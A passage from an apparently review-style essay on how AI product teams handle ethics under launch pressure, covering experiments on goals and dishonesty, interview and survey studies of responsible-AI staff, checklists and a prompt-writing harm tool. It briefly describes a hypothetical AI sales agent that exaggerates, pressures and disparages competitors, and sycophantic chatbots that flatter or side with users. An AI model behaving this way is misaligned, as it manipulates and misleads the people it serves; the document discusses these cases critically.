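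In the do-your-best group, 10.5% of students overstated their results at least once, compared with 22.7% of those with an unpaid goal and 30.2% of those with a paid goal. Students lied most often when they had just missed the goal. In rounds where a student had made eight valid words, one short of the goal, the do-your-best group claimed a ninth word in 15% of cases, the unpaid-goal group in 34% and the paid-goal group in 48%.

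The evidence for the paid goal is stronger than for the unpaid one. Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. The result for the share of liars in the unpaid-goal group was barely significant (p = 0.048) and would not be significant in an ordinary two-sided test. The difference between the paid and unpaid groups wasn't significant. Most students in every group were honest, and only one took money for a round they had admitted failing. The goals didn't clearly improve performance either, since neither goal group made significantly more words than the students who were just doing their best.

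The one-minute rounds made it hard to reach nine words, but the students had at least 25 minutes to mark their work, so haste doesn't explain the lying here. The result may not generalise. Keith (2018) repeated a different American experiment on goals, in which 101 people worked on a search task, and did not find the expected effects on unethical behaviour. Steadily rising targets did make people feel less committed and less fairly treated.

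A product team whose model scores 89 on a test with a pass mark of 90 is in much the same position as a student who is one word short of the goal. The team can't easily report a false score, because other people can usually see the results. Schweitzer and colleagues expected goals to do less damage where performance is visible. But the team can still run the test again, discard a prompt that looks faulty, or decide that the pass mark was somewhat arbitrary. Any of these might be justified, but the decision is easier to trust when someone with no stake in the launch makes it.

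### Codes, pledges and reminders

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects decisions. The study asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it. All participants then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of which came from questions programmers had posted online.

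The code made no significant difference in any of the situations. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software kept a diesel car's emissions within legal limits only during regulators' tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would build such software, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't, so there was plenty of room for the code to improve their answers.

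The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested only what a written code adds to such a general statement. It also recorded only what participants said they would do, and people may act differently at work. A small effect might have shown up in a larger sample.

One secondary finding is more encouraging. After answering the questions, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of them had agreed to write the cheating software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting a decision to a notorious story may influence developers more than a code of ethics does. This is plausible, but knowledge of the story wasn't randomly assigned. Students who follow the news might have refused anyway, and recognising the scandal behind a question makes it easy to give the right answer.

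Signing a pledge doesn't look promising either. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people filled in tax and insurance forms more honestly if they signed a declaration at the start instead of the end. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports no such effect in five related experiments or in a large direct replication. Five of its seven authors also wrote the 2012 paper.

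In *Biased Programmers?*, the experiment closest to real AI work, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) recruited about 400 machine learning engineers, most from a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information found in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also included pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether the programs treated them differently.

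The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four versions of the task. The first group received training data that represented some kinds of people poorly, a common problem in practice. The second received data without this problem. The third received the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a plain-language paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data. Within each group, the researchers also varied how they rewarded good performance.

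Bad data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

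The success of those who understood the paper is hard to interpret, because they may have been better engineers. The finding on incentives is firmer, because Cowgill and colleagues assigned both data and rewards at random. It suggests that a bonus for fairness will achieve less in a team that lacks the data to address the problem. Extra review time may also achieve less if reviewers have no good way to investigate a concern.

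### Why a laboratory minute is not a release quarter

Together, these experiments don't show that haste makes people unethical. Walking past a sick stranger, lying about a die roll and writing a biased program are different failings, and a cause of one needn't cause the others. The dice experiments test most directly whether haste makes people dishonest, and the larger ones found no effect. Cheng and colleagues also cite studies in which time pressure or a distracting task made people more honest. They add that some researchers who study dishonesty face accusations of cheating in that work, which is one more reason to prefer the preregistered studies.

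A deeper problem with applying the dice results to a launch is that a student reporting a roll already knows the honest answer. The eight-second limit only removes the chance to think twice about giving it. A team with a doubtful model needs time to find the answer, by reading conversations and by writing and running a new test. Another week could therefore reveal a serious fault even if extra time for reflection doesn't make anyone more honest.

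Product teams also have options that laboratory subjects don't. They know the release date months ahead, so they can drop a feature, ask for more testers or raise a concern with somebody senior. They can also spend those months persuading one another that the concern is minor. The subjects in these experiments mostly decided alone, once, among strangers, and their careers didn't depend on the result. The experiments are therefore probably a poor guide to how real teams behave. They could overstate the effect of a deadline, because real teams have more ways to cope with it, or understate the effect, because real teams have more to lose by missing it.

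### A field experiment inside a company

Role-play can make an experiment somewhat more like real management. *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020) describes studies in which people read different arguments about bias, then act as managers deciding whether to adopt AI for hiring or lending. But participants in a role-play are not under pressure to meet a launch date they have promised to a senior executive. To learn whether time or authority improves real decisions, a company would have to randomly vary how much of each its own teams have.

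One change to try is extra review time, for example five working days between finishing a candidate model and deciding whether to launch it. The team couldn't use those days to add features, and its managers would have to move its targets back by the same amount, or the extra time would feel like a penalty. A second change is a blocking right, which would let a named reviewer outside the team's chain of command stop a release until the team had dealt with a concern. An executive could overrule the reviewer only in writing.

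The lottery should assign whole teams rather than single releases, because a team that had a blocking right for one release and not for the next would carry over its habits. For the same reason, reviewers shouldn't serve teams in different groups.

The number of teams is a serious obstacle, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose that outside judges would find a serious fault in 30% of ordinary releases, and that extra review time would halve this to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 120 releases with extra time and 120 without. Releases by the same team tend to resemble each other, so the true requirement is larger by a factor of

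1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of releases per team and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than releases by different teams) to 1 (identical). With six releases per team and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.5. That makes 180 releases, or 30 teams, on each side.

The company could test both changes with the same 60 teams. Fifteen would get extra time, 15 a blocking right, 15 both and 15 neither, so the company could still compare 30 teams with each change to 30 without it. This works well if the two changes act separately. If extra time helps only when somebody has a blocking right, the company would also want to measure how much one change alters the effect of the other. Detecting an alteration as large as the effect of a single change would take about four times as many teams.

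The experiment would have to use smaller products, such as AI features in a phone or an office suite, or pool teams from several companies, because no company has 60 teams that each release a flagship chatbot. Its results might not hold for the biggest launches, where the pressure is probably greatest.

Outsiders should judge the results, because the company and its reviewers both have an interest in them. The judges should test every candidate model, including those that never shipped, without knowing which group it came from. They could then count the faults that reached users and the good releases that a reviewer delayed needlessly. The number of blocked launches would be a bad measure, since teams with the right to block will almost certainly block more. Cowgill and colleagues were able to score each program against real test results, but nobody has an equivalent for whether a chatbot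 flatters people too much. Several judges would therefore have to rate the same conversations independently, using criteria they had set beforehand. A second panel could read the evidence each team had on the day of its decision, without knowing what happened next, and say whether the decision was reasonable.

The analysis would have to count every team in the group the lottery assigned it to, even if the team ignored its extra days, because leaving teams out could bias the comparison. In a well-known experiment on cooperation, people who had to decide within ten seconds gave more money to a common pot than people who had to wait, but the researchers had left out everyone who missed the limit, according to the Association for Psychological Science's account of a later replication. Without the slow people, the two groups may differ in more than the time they had. In a company, the teams that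 skip their review days are probably the ones under the most pressure, so leaving them out would make extra time look better than it is.

Before it knows the results, the company should also commit to publishing them, and it should let the outside judges keep a copy of the data. All teams would keep the existing safety tests, so users of the comparison group's products would be no worse off than they are now. A company that already plans to give reviewers a blocking right could run a simpler version of the experiment by introducing the right over a year, a few teams at a time, in random order. The teams still waiting would serve as the comparison group, and every team would have the right by the end.

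## What practitioners report in interviews and surveys

Researchers rarely get to watch an AI product team make a decision, so they mostly ask people about it afterwards. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them as they go, and two were controlled experiments.

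More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners made this complaint in 2019 and were still making it in 2025. This is a count of papers, so it doesn't show how many launches are affected. The papers also aren't 120 independent confirmations, because researchers often start from the same theory, and those who look for a gap between policy and practice are likely to find one. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and *Minimum Viable Ethics*, for example, both build on Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling.

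The review has weaknesses of its own. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing. Some of its figures also conflict. In one place, 130 of the 161 papers (about 80%) include participants from the United States, but in another the American share is 38.42%, which may measure something else, such as each country's share of all recruitment. The interview studies are listed as having between 12 and 55 participants with a standard deviation of 25.79, which is impossible because a standard deviation can't be much more than half the range (here 21.5). These discrepancies don't undermine the main findings, but they are a reason to treat the percentages as rough. Only nine papers included anyone from Asia, so the evidence mostly describes Western companies whichever American figure is right.

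### Launch dates

An applied scientist on an ethics team, interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics*, described joining a high-priority launch. The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but the scientist was told that the product would ship in three months and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

More often, the problem is that feature teams and RAI staff plan over different periods. Product goals in the same study ran from two weeks to three months. A fix such as collecting better data takes longer than that, so teams choose shorter tasks in one planning round after another. Interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said that leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and that product teams were usually friendly about ethics work until it threatened to delay the launch.

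Product teams also tend to ask for help late, after they have trained a model and shortly before they release it. By then only small repairs are possible. One practitioner had learned to focus on fixes that a team could still apply at that stage, and had mostly stopped recommending new data. One company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its main upcoming products, and the list broke other systems at the company. Some teams did not share their release dates, which made it hard for responsible AI staff to plan.

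Several people told Ali and colleagues that their work went well when a team consulted them while a product was still an idea. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought that early involvement would remove most of the anger about delays. (All interviewees' names here are pseudonyms.) Early consultation is a sensible remedy for problems that people can foresee, such as unrepresentative data. It helps less when a tester finds that a chatbot feels wrong, because testers can only discover that by using the model after it has been built.

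A few practitioners who had worked on generative AI said that people inside the company had already known about some of the faults that dominated the news after a release, but nobody had made fixing them a priority. But some interviewees defended releasing imperfect products to learn from their use. One supported marketing a new technology as very experimental, which lowered expectations and made it easier to release.

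### Thin staffing

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone instead of in a team. Many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed.

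By 2023, when the interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics* took place, 21 of 26 participants had full-time jobs. The two groups aren't comparable enough to call this a trend, because the researchers recruited differently and at different companies. Even with full-time jobs, people could be asked to do ethics work for free. One participant said this happened informally after their company laid off a senior ethics employee and wanted some of that person's work continued.

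Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI teams are especially short of designers, policy specialists and people who deal with users. For a consumer chatbot, these are probably the worst roles to lack, because the people in them are the most likely to know how a conversation affected someone. They also found that some practitioners avoid responsible AI work and choose projects with more resources, which makes the shortage worse.

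Small teams must choose what to work on, and *Minimum Viable Ethics* found that they favoured quick fixes, crises and parts of a product with many users, partly because this work showed their value to the company. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but a fault that badly hurts a few people will rank low until it becomes a crisis. RAI staff briefly gain power during a crisis, and one said they could then be more "heavy-handed" in fixing a model.

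### Metrics that miss harm

Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said a lack of suitable metrics was one of their biggest problems. Those in product teams had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or the rate at which users left. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none. GPT-4o's sycophantic update, which did well in its A/B test, is a good example of their worry.

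Companies demand irrefutable numbers before they accept lower user engagement, but such numbers may be impossible to get. James, a doctoral student, told Ali and colleagues that during an internship, his team had to prove that slowing some possibly harmful activity on a platform would lose less money than leaving it alone. He never saw evidence that strong during the internship, and the company's data systems weren't set up to produce it.

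Even a good metric may not lead to change. One team in *Minimum Viable Ethics* managed to add a fairness measure to its company's A/B testing platform, but a participant said that getting people to act on it was a separate challenge. RAI staff also find it hard to prove their worth, because nobody can count the harms that a change prevented. An engineer who wanted to promote better local civic content met resistance from a product team that thought it involved too few users to affect the team's main goals.

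When ethics staff gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%. Often there was no legal standard or agreed answer. The engineers have a reasonable complaint too, because someone with a deadline can't do much with an open-ended instruction to be fair. But any number chosen to satisfy them may replace fairness as the goal.

### Pushback

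Responsible AI staff have much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because a fix may delay a release or remove a feature, while measuring rarely upsets anyone's plans. An applied scientist in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described a generative AI product whose ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it considered the function an exciting selling point. It eventually accepted more cautious settings elsewhere but kept the function.

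That may have been a decent compromise. Both teams had reasons, and an ethics team can be overcautious. Many of the RAI staff in the study thought that product teams should make the final decision, because those teams understood the product and the trade-offs better. Still, the negotiation was unequal, because the ethics team could only try to persuade the product team, which could refuse.

Ethics teams can't always count on support from senior management, for reasons that would be familiar to the managers Jackall studied. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of somebody else's launch, because those at the top had nothing to gain from doing so.

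The same researchers also spoke to a director, Siva, who didn't work on ethics. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and bristled at the suggestion. He said, correctly, that a small team couldn't keep auditing every product. He also said he had never noticed an ethical problem close to or after a launch, and that such problems rarely surface in a well-managed company. Academics had repeatedly criticised his company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva may not have known about the criticism or may have thought it was wrong. Either way, his answer is close to what Meyer and Rowan called the logic of confidence, in which people assume that procedures work and so don't check.

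### Burnout and insecure jobs

A few of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed described stress from their responsible AI (RAI) work, and the interviewers noticed that some people's voices changed when they discussed ethical tensions or accountability. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, less than a year after the interviews, though the researchers didn't claim that the work had caused them to leave. Across the wider literature, Deng and colleagues found that RAI staff often take on tasks beyond their formal roles to keep the work going, and that researchers commonly blame understaffing for burnout. This is plausible, but interviews with RAI staff alone can't show whether they burn out more than the engineers and managers they work with, who also face launch deadlines.

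Companies laid off several participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, some before the study began and some after their interviews. One participant said that the work of ethics teams could be "wiped out overnight". These teams' funding often depended on the personal support of individual executives, and product teams that used to cooperate with them sometimes stopped when money became tight.

Reorganisations do damage even when everybody keeps their job. Responsible AI staff without formal authority rely on knowing whom to ask and who will listen, and reorganisations break those relationships. James had three bosses during his three-month internship and couldn't find out what his team had already tried. In a product team, a manager who agrees in March to allow extra testing may have moved to another product by the April launch meeting.

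### Who takes the risk of speaking up

Ali and colleagues argue that all this shifts the risk of ethics work from the company to the individual. Delaying a launch over a concern hurts the metrics on which people's jobs depend. If there is no procedure for raising the concern, someone has to take it to senior people in their own name, and that person gets blamed for the delay. If the concern was justified, the harm never happens, so they can't point to it to justify the delay.

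Sam, who had worked at a large technology company before moving to a non-profit, said loudly calling for more caution was risky because it was "not built into the process". Dave had started his company's AI ethics initiatives but left. He expected that he would one day notice a serious problem around the time of a launch and have to become a whistleblower without any protection. He also said people in his position were often too junior to be deciding whether to stop a product.

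Raising ethical concerns is riskier for some employees. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies while studying for a doctorate, said that people who had experienced discrimination often cared most about ethics work. She felt that she had to speak up when something terrible was happening and stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020, as evidence of what could happen to people who spoke up. If the participants are right, the employees most likely to raise a concern about discrimination also take the greatest risk by doing so.

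These accounts can't show how often companies punish people for raising concerns. The researchers didn't count demotions or dismissals, and people may overestimate the danger after one famous case. But a tester who expects to be punished for speaking up may stay silent even if they are wrong about the risk. This fear also affected the research. Four of the 25 participants refused to be recorded, and others worried about being quoted directly.

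Product managers also have careers to protect. Jae, a product manager in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, said that promotions depended heavily on shipping things, and that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to move forward was a disaster for the company. If the uneasy tester objects, the manager may miss a promotion, and the tester may get a worse review for annoying the manager. The concern may therefore be dropped even if both of them mean well.

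Seniority and leadership can make raising concerns less risky. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that coworkers listened to their concerns because of their rank, but a data scientist who volunteered on responsible AI work said more senior people made the decisions and weren't open to scrutiny. Arjun, another product manager in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, thought leaders who clearly expect care make it easier for everyone else to voice concerns.

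### How practitioners reason about a dilemma

Most interview studies ask people about obstacles to ethical work. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) instead asked 11 practitioners how they would decide three hypothetical cases about agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. All the participants helped to develop, market or sell such systems.

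In one case, a company tells an AI sales agent to make as many sales as possible. The agent exaggerates, pressures people to decide quickly and disparages competitors. None of this is illegal and the best human salespeople do the same, but complaints rise sharply. A colleague suggests letting each business customer choose how aggressive its agent should be. The participants had to say what their company should do and explain why.

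Most people rarely weighed values such as fairness, privacy and dignity, although the researchers had expected them to. Many talked about the law, company policy or business practice. The researchers sorted the answers into three kinds of reasoning. Customer-centred answers concentrated on legality, business interests and the customer's right to choose. One software engineer thought a tool's users were responsible for how they used it, and asked whether OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, would be at fault if someone used it to plan a robbery. Design-centred answers relied on safeguards, such as having a person make the final decision. Ethics-centred answers, such as a product manager's comment that something "doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong", appealed directly to right and wrong.

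Most participants each favoured one kind of reasoning throughout. One product manager, for example, gave ethics-centred answers to eight of the ten questions. Roberts and Zarrin suggest that colleagues who reason differently may talk past each other. In a launch meeting, for instance, a tester could say that the model's flattery is bad for people, a manager could reply that users can choose another tone in the settings, and each could think the other had missed the point.

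Participants answered explicit ethical dilemmas in business terms, but this is weak evidence of ethical fading because most of the questions asked what an employee or executive should do, which invites business answers. The sorting also depended on judgement, and one engineering manager appears as an example of design-centred reasoning in one place and as consistently customer-centred in another. The study had 11 participants, who faced no deadline and had nothing at stake, so it is best read as a source of ideas about why colleagues misunderstand each other.

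### What the surveys add

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but they are less likely to reach people who work on AI products. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* surveyed 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Only about half were product managers, and almost a quarter worked in product marketing. About a fifth worked in IT, and many of the rest were in fields such as manufacturing, retail and finance. To qualify, people only had to use generative AI in their daily work or build it into products, so someone who used a chatbot to draft emails could take part.

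| Practice | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 42.6% |
| Asking about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% |
| Testing for fairness or bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing generative AI tools | 25.4% |
| Adversarial testing or red teaming | 14.2% |
| None of the listed practices | 19.8% |

The ranking is more informative than the exact percentages. People mostly did things they could do alone without slowing anyone down. Red teaming, which might reveal a reason to delay a release, came last. Training is an exception because employers usually have to arrange it, but it doesn't delay a launch either.

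One headline number in the same survey is unreliable. 76.57% of people said the unclear meaning of "responsibility" was a challenge, yet 27.39% said they faced none of the challenges. These add up to more than 100%, so either some people gave contradictory answers or the figures contain an error. The survey is also a useful check on the interviews, in which RAI staff often complain about a lack of support. Only 17.49% of survey respondents named this as a challenge. Product people may have the support they need, or may attempt less work that requires it.

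The survey also linked practices to conditions at work, and here the description exaggerates the effect. According to the paper's summary, good conditions make some practices up to fourteen times more likely. The calculation was actually about odds, where

odds = chance that something happens ÷ chance that it doesn't.

The odds of doing adversarial testing were 14.44 times as high for people whose organisation had a policy on generative AI. If 3% of people without a policy do such testing, their odds are 3 ÷ 97, or about 0.03. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of about 0.45, or a 31% chance, which is roughly ten times the original share. The gap between the ratio of odds and the ratio of probabilities is wider for common practices. Having RAI principles was associated with 7.06 times the odds of taking training. If 25% would take training without principles, about 70% would with them, which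 is less than three times as many.

These differences are still large, but they don't show that policies cause better practice. Each respondent reported both the policy and the practice, and people who do red teaming are more likely to know that their company has a policy on it. Companies that care about the subject may also introduce both at once.

*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller survey that supports the complaint that ethical guidelines don't reach daily work. The researchers interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51, whom they found through their own contacts, online forums and professional groups. Just over half of the 51 worked in software development, and another 27.5% in both software and AI. The result agrees with the larger literature but adds little evidence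 to it.

Executives seem to agree. In 2024 Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues' summary, organisations struggled to apply the RAI guidelines that large technology companies had published, mainly because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development. This explanation is more comfortable for executives than the one their staff give, which is that launch dates leave no time to follow the guidelines. Somebody else could write better guidelines, but the executives would have to move the dates themselves.

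### What has improved

Practitioners know much more about responsible AI than they did in 2019. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had never considered that fairness or explainability was relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, people outside responsible AI roles could usually explain why it mattered.

The best evidence of a change in attitudes to AI ethics comes from Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, these practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of responsible AI work. Most comparisons over time use different people in each period, so a difference may only reflect who took part. For example, a 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues found more concern about fairness than Holstein and colleagues had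 found in 2019, but it sampled differently. Vaast avoided that problem, but the practitioners may have noticed more concern because they had become more senior or had already been interviewed about it.

Companies have also created jobs in responsible AI (RAI). Recent studies describe RAI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, whereas earlier studies mostly found individual enthusiasts. Some developers now routinely test for fairness, and some teams consider bias while they are still defining the problem a model should solve. More companies also use tools and checklists.

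In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, the companies with the most developed procedures required product teams to pass a responsible AI (RAI) review before release, as they did for privacy and security. Teams expected the review, so they had to consider possible harms beforehand. Participants said that senior leaders read the review documents closely and sometimes challenged data that looked cherry-picked. This is an improvement on relying on volunteers to ask for favours, but one of the study's bleakest stories, about the three-month launch, came from a company with such procedures.

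Practitioners' awareness of responsible AI (RAI) has grown more than the priority they give it. Deng and colleagues found that people who recognise RAI values in principle don't always put them first in their daily work. They also note that recent studies still report large gaps in staffing between RAI and core development. In a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which Roberts and Zarrin took as their starting point, AI practitioners tended to rate RAI values as less important overall than the public did.

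The two trends are compatible. Learning about a problem takes a company little effort, but giving it priority means moving people and dates. Rising awareness may even produce more complaints, because staff who know what a proper evaluation involves are more likely to notice that they have no time for one. If so, companies may have made some progress since 2019 despite the steady complaints.

### Who did not take part

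The main interview studies found participants in similar ways and left similar people out.

| Study | People interviewed | How the researchers found them | Who was missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organisations | Referrals from other participants | Only three had legal roles |
| *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* | 25 people, mostly ethics workers | Direct messages, LinkedIn and referrals | Only four worked in AI without a focus on RAI |
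| *Minimum Viable Ethics* | 26 people at eight companies | LinkedIn, personal networks, online groups and referrals | The researchers did not seek out legal or policy teams |
| *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* | 25 product managers | A technology company's call for volunteers, emails and referrals | Nobody ranked above director |

Interviews probably make conflict over ethics look more common than it is, because people who care about a subject are more willing to spend an hour discussing it and tend to recommend colleagues who care as well. But refusals can make conflict look less common. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, the lead researcher contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because their company's lawyers had advised them about intellectual property, and some of them may have had the worst stories to tell.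 Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Practitioners' accounts can also be self-flattering. RAI staff describe themselves as the people who saw the danger and couldn't get anyone to listen. They may be right, but staff in almost any support department would say that they need more money and that colleagues consult them too late. Tenbrunsel's work on memory suggests that they may also remember having objected more clearly than they did. Product managers give flattering accounts too. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Peter, who works with many other teams, says he trusted colleagues to have already approved a tool as responsible.

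Across the studies, nearly everyone places the decision with someone else. Software engineers in a 2023 study by Widder and colleagues saw product managers as the decision-makers they had to convince before certain ethical steps could happen. Responsible AI staff also pointed to product managers. Product managers pointed to the executives above them, and some assumed that specialist teams were handling ethics. Bandura would call this displacement of responsibility. It may be an excuse, but it may also accurately describe a hierarchy in which only a few people can change a launch date.

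Interviews with those few people would help settle the question, but such interviews are scarce. When RAI staff say that leaders push back because of investors or competitors, they are partly guessing at other people's motives. An executive might have a better reason, such as needing the new release to fix a fault in the current version. Bughin's survey reached executives, but answers to a general question about guidelines can't show why somebody refused to delay a particular release.

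The studies also largely leave out lawyers, which is even more surprising. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that a single lawyer who declares something a legal requirement can override any amount of disagreement from executives. If that is true, lawyers have more power than any other staff to stop a launch. Their advice also affected the evidence by keeping some employees from taking part in the studies.

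Technology companies have other ties to the research. Google funded *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* has a co-author who worked at Google Research. These ties don't seem to have softened the findings. Anonymity is a bigger problem, because although it protects participants, it keeps readers from checking an account against the company's records or a colleague's account of the same launch.

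Finally, most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were about older kinds of AI that predict or classify, not chatbots. The researchers call for studies inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff there may have more power than the people in these studies, because rivals compete to hire them and some joined out of concern about AI's dangers. They may also be under more pressure, because their companies are racing to release the next model. The interviews give good reasons to ask a chatbot team about its deadlines, its metrics and who can safely object, but we can't infer the team's answers from them.

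## Checklists, workshops and review tools in use

Practitioners who find it risky to raise concerns often want a formal procedure that makes raising them part of somebody's job. But Deng and colleagues found that the toolkits, guidelines and similar aids companies use often don't suit the product a team is building. A tool is useful if it gets a team to discuss something it would otherwise have missed, but it can also do damage if the team treats a completed form as proof that it has thought about the problem.

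### One checklist, from design to use

By 2020 many organisations had published AI ethics checklists, mostly with little input from the people who would use them. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to write a better one, focused on harm that falls unfairly on some groups of people. Participants suggested changes to each item and reacted to storyboards of teams using the list. The resulting checklist covers six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to monitoring after launch.

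Checklists have a mixed record in other fields. Airline pilots skipped items that they thought other checks already covered, and misuse of checklists contributed to several crashes in the 1980s. Surgeons at first refused to use theirs. Madaio and colleagues preferred the example of structural engineering, where a checklist is used to confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. Most earlier AI checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions. In their own checklist, Madaio and colleagues told teams to "scrutinize" plans for possible harms and to weigh these against the benefits for each group. They set no pass marks, which some participants had feared teams would game.

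Participants hoped that a checklist would protect people who speak up. One said their company had no checkpoint for raising concerns, so the only way to raise one was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another wanted everyone to have a "big red button" they could press without becoming known as a troublemaker. Accessibility, the work of making products usable by disabled people, offered a precedent. One participant recalled that teams used to ship despite accessibility problems and now "definitely block shipping" because of them. There is also some support from hospitals, where nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after surgical checklists were introduced.

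Some of the same practitioners worried that a checklist would make people complacent. One remembered colleagues who ticked off a software security checklist and wrongly assumed that they were safe. Another pointed out that product managers can be rewarded for looking as if they have done the right thing. Nobody had yet used the new checklist on a product, so these concerns were based on expectations and experience in other fields.

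Four years later, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported how 13 practitioners from seven organisations had adapted the checklist or would adapt it. Only three had used it, so the study mostly records what people expected to do.

The most useful part of using a checklist may be deciding which items apply. One participant, who had used a different ethics checklist, described discussing it at a half-day meeting at the start of a project. When somebody later asked why a model included race or gender, the team could point to that discussion, where they had agreed they needed the information to measure unequal effects. Another participant thought that after a few projects the awareness people gained mattered more than the template.

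Other items were hard to act on. One participant loved a question about whom a system would give power to or take power from, but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it. The same person wanted to add fairness to existing privacy reviews because staff were tired of new reviews. That would probably get more people to consider fairness, but Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness could end up being treated as part of privacy. A privacy review would also be a poor way to catch sycophancy, since a chatbot can flatter users without revealing personal data.

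Participants generally expected product managers to adapt the checklist, but didn't know who should judge whether a team had completed an item, or who could stop a project after a bad result. One wanted a trained adviser with the authority to approve the work. Another feared that if a compliance officer made every project use the checklist, people would treat it as "busywork". This participant said the checklist was useful to people who discussed ethics in good faith, but didn't know how to get a company to discuss ethics that way.

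### The same item, early and late

One checklist item is to test a prototype with many kinds of users, even if it already meets the team's fairness criteria, because testing may reveal harms the criteria don't cover. If the team can't fix such a harm, it should write down why and consider abandoning the product. The following example of a team using this item is invented.

A chatbot team reaches this item on the checklist six weeks before launch. Someone asks which users are unlike the testers, and a colleague from customer support mentions people who write late at night after an argument with their partner. The team finds a few volunteers who have used a chatbot this way and reads their conversations with the new model. The model sides with the user every time, and the team still has time to retrain it.

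The next release is behind schedule, and the team reaches the same item two days before launch. The product manager marks it "done" and links to the A/B test, which included thousands of people of many kinds. This isn't a lie, but the test measured what users liked on average, and nobody read any of the conversations. In the project records, the item looks equally complete for both releases.

A reviewer could tell the difference by asking what the team learned, what it changed and which conversations it read. The last question matters because a team that looked carefully and found nothing would have little else to report. Participants in the 2020 study wanted to use the checklist when their teams already paused. This saves effort, but a team that pauses just before launch can do little about what it finds.

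### Warnings while someone writes a prompt

Farsight shows people possible harms inside the software where they write prompts, the instructions that turn a general AI model into a particular application, so they do not have to remember to open a checklist. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues developed the tool at Google after consulting ten employees (*Farsight*, 2024). None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms when writing a prompt.

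Farsight compares a prompt with news reports in a database of AI incidents and displays the closest matches. A language model also suggests how people might use the application, whom it could affect and how it could hurt them. The developer can add, edit and delete these suggestions in a diagram, which a simpler version, Farsight Lite, leaves out.

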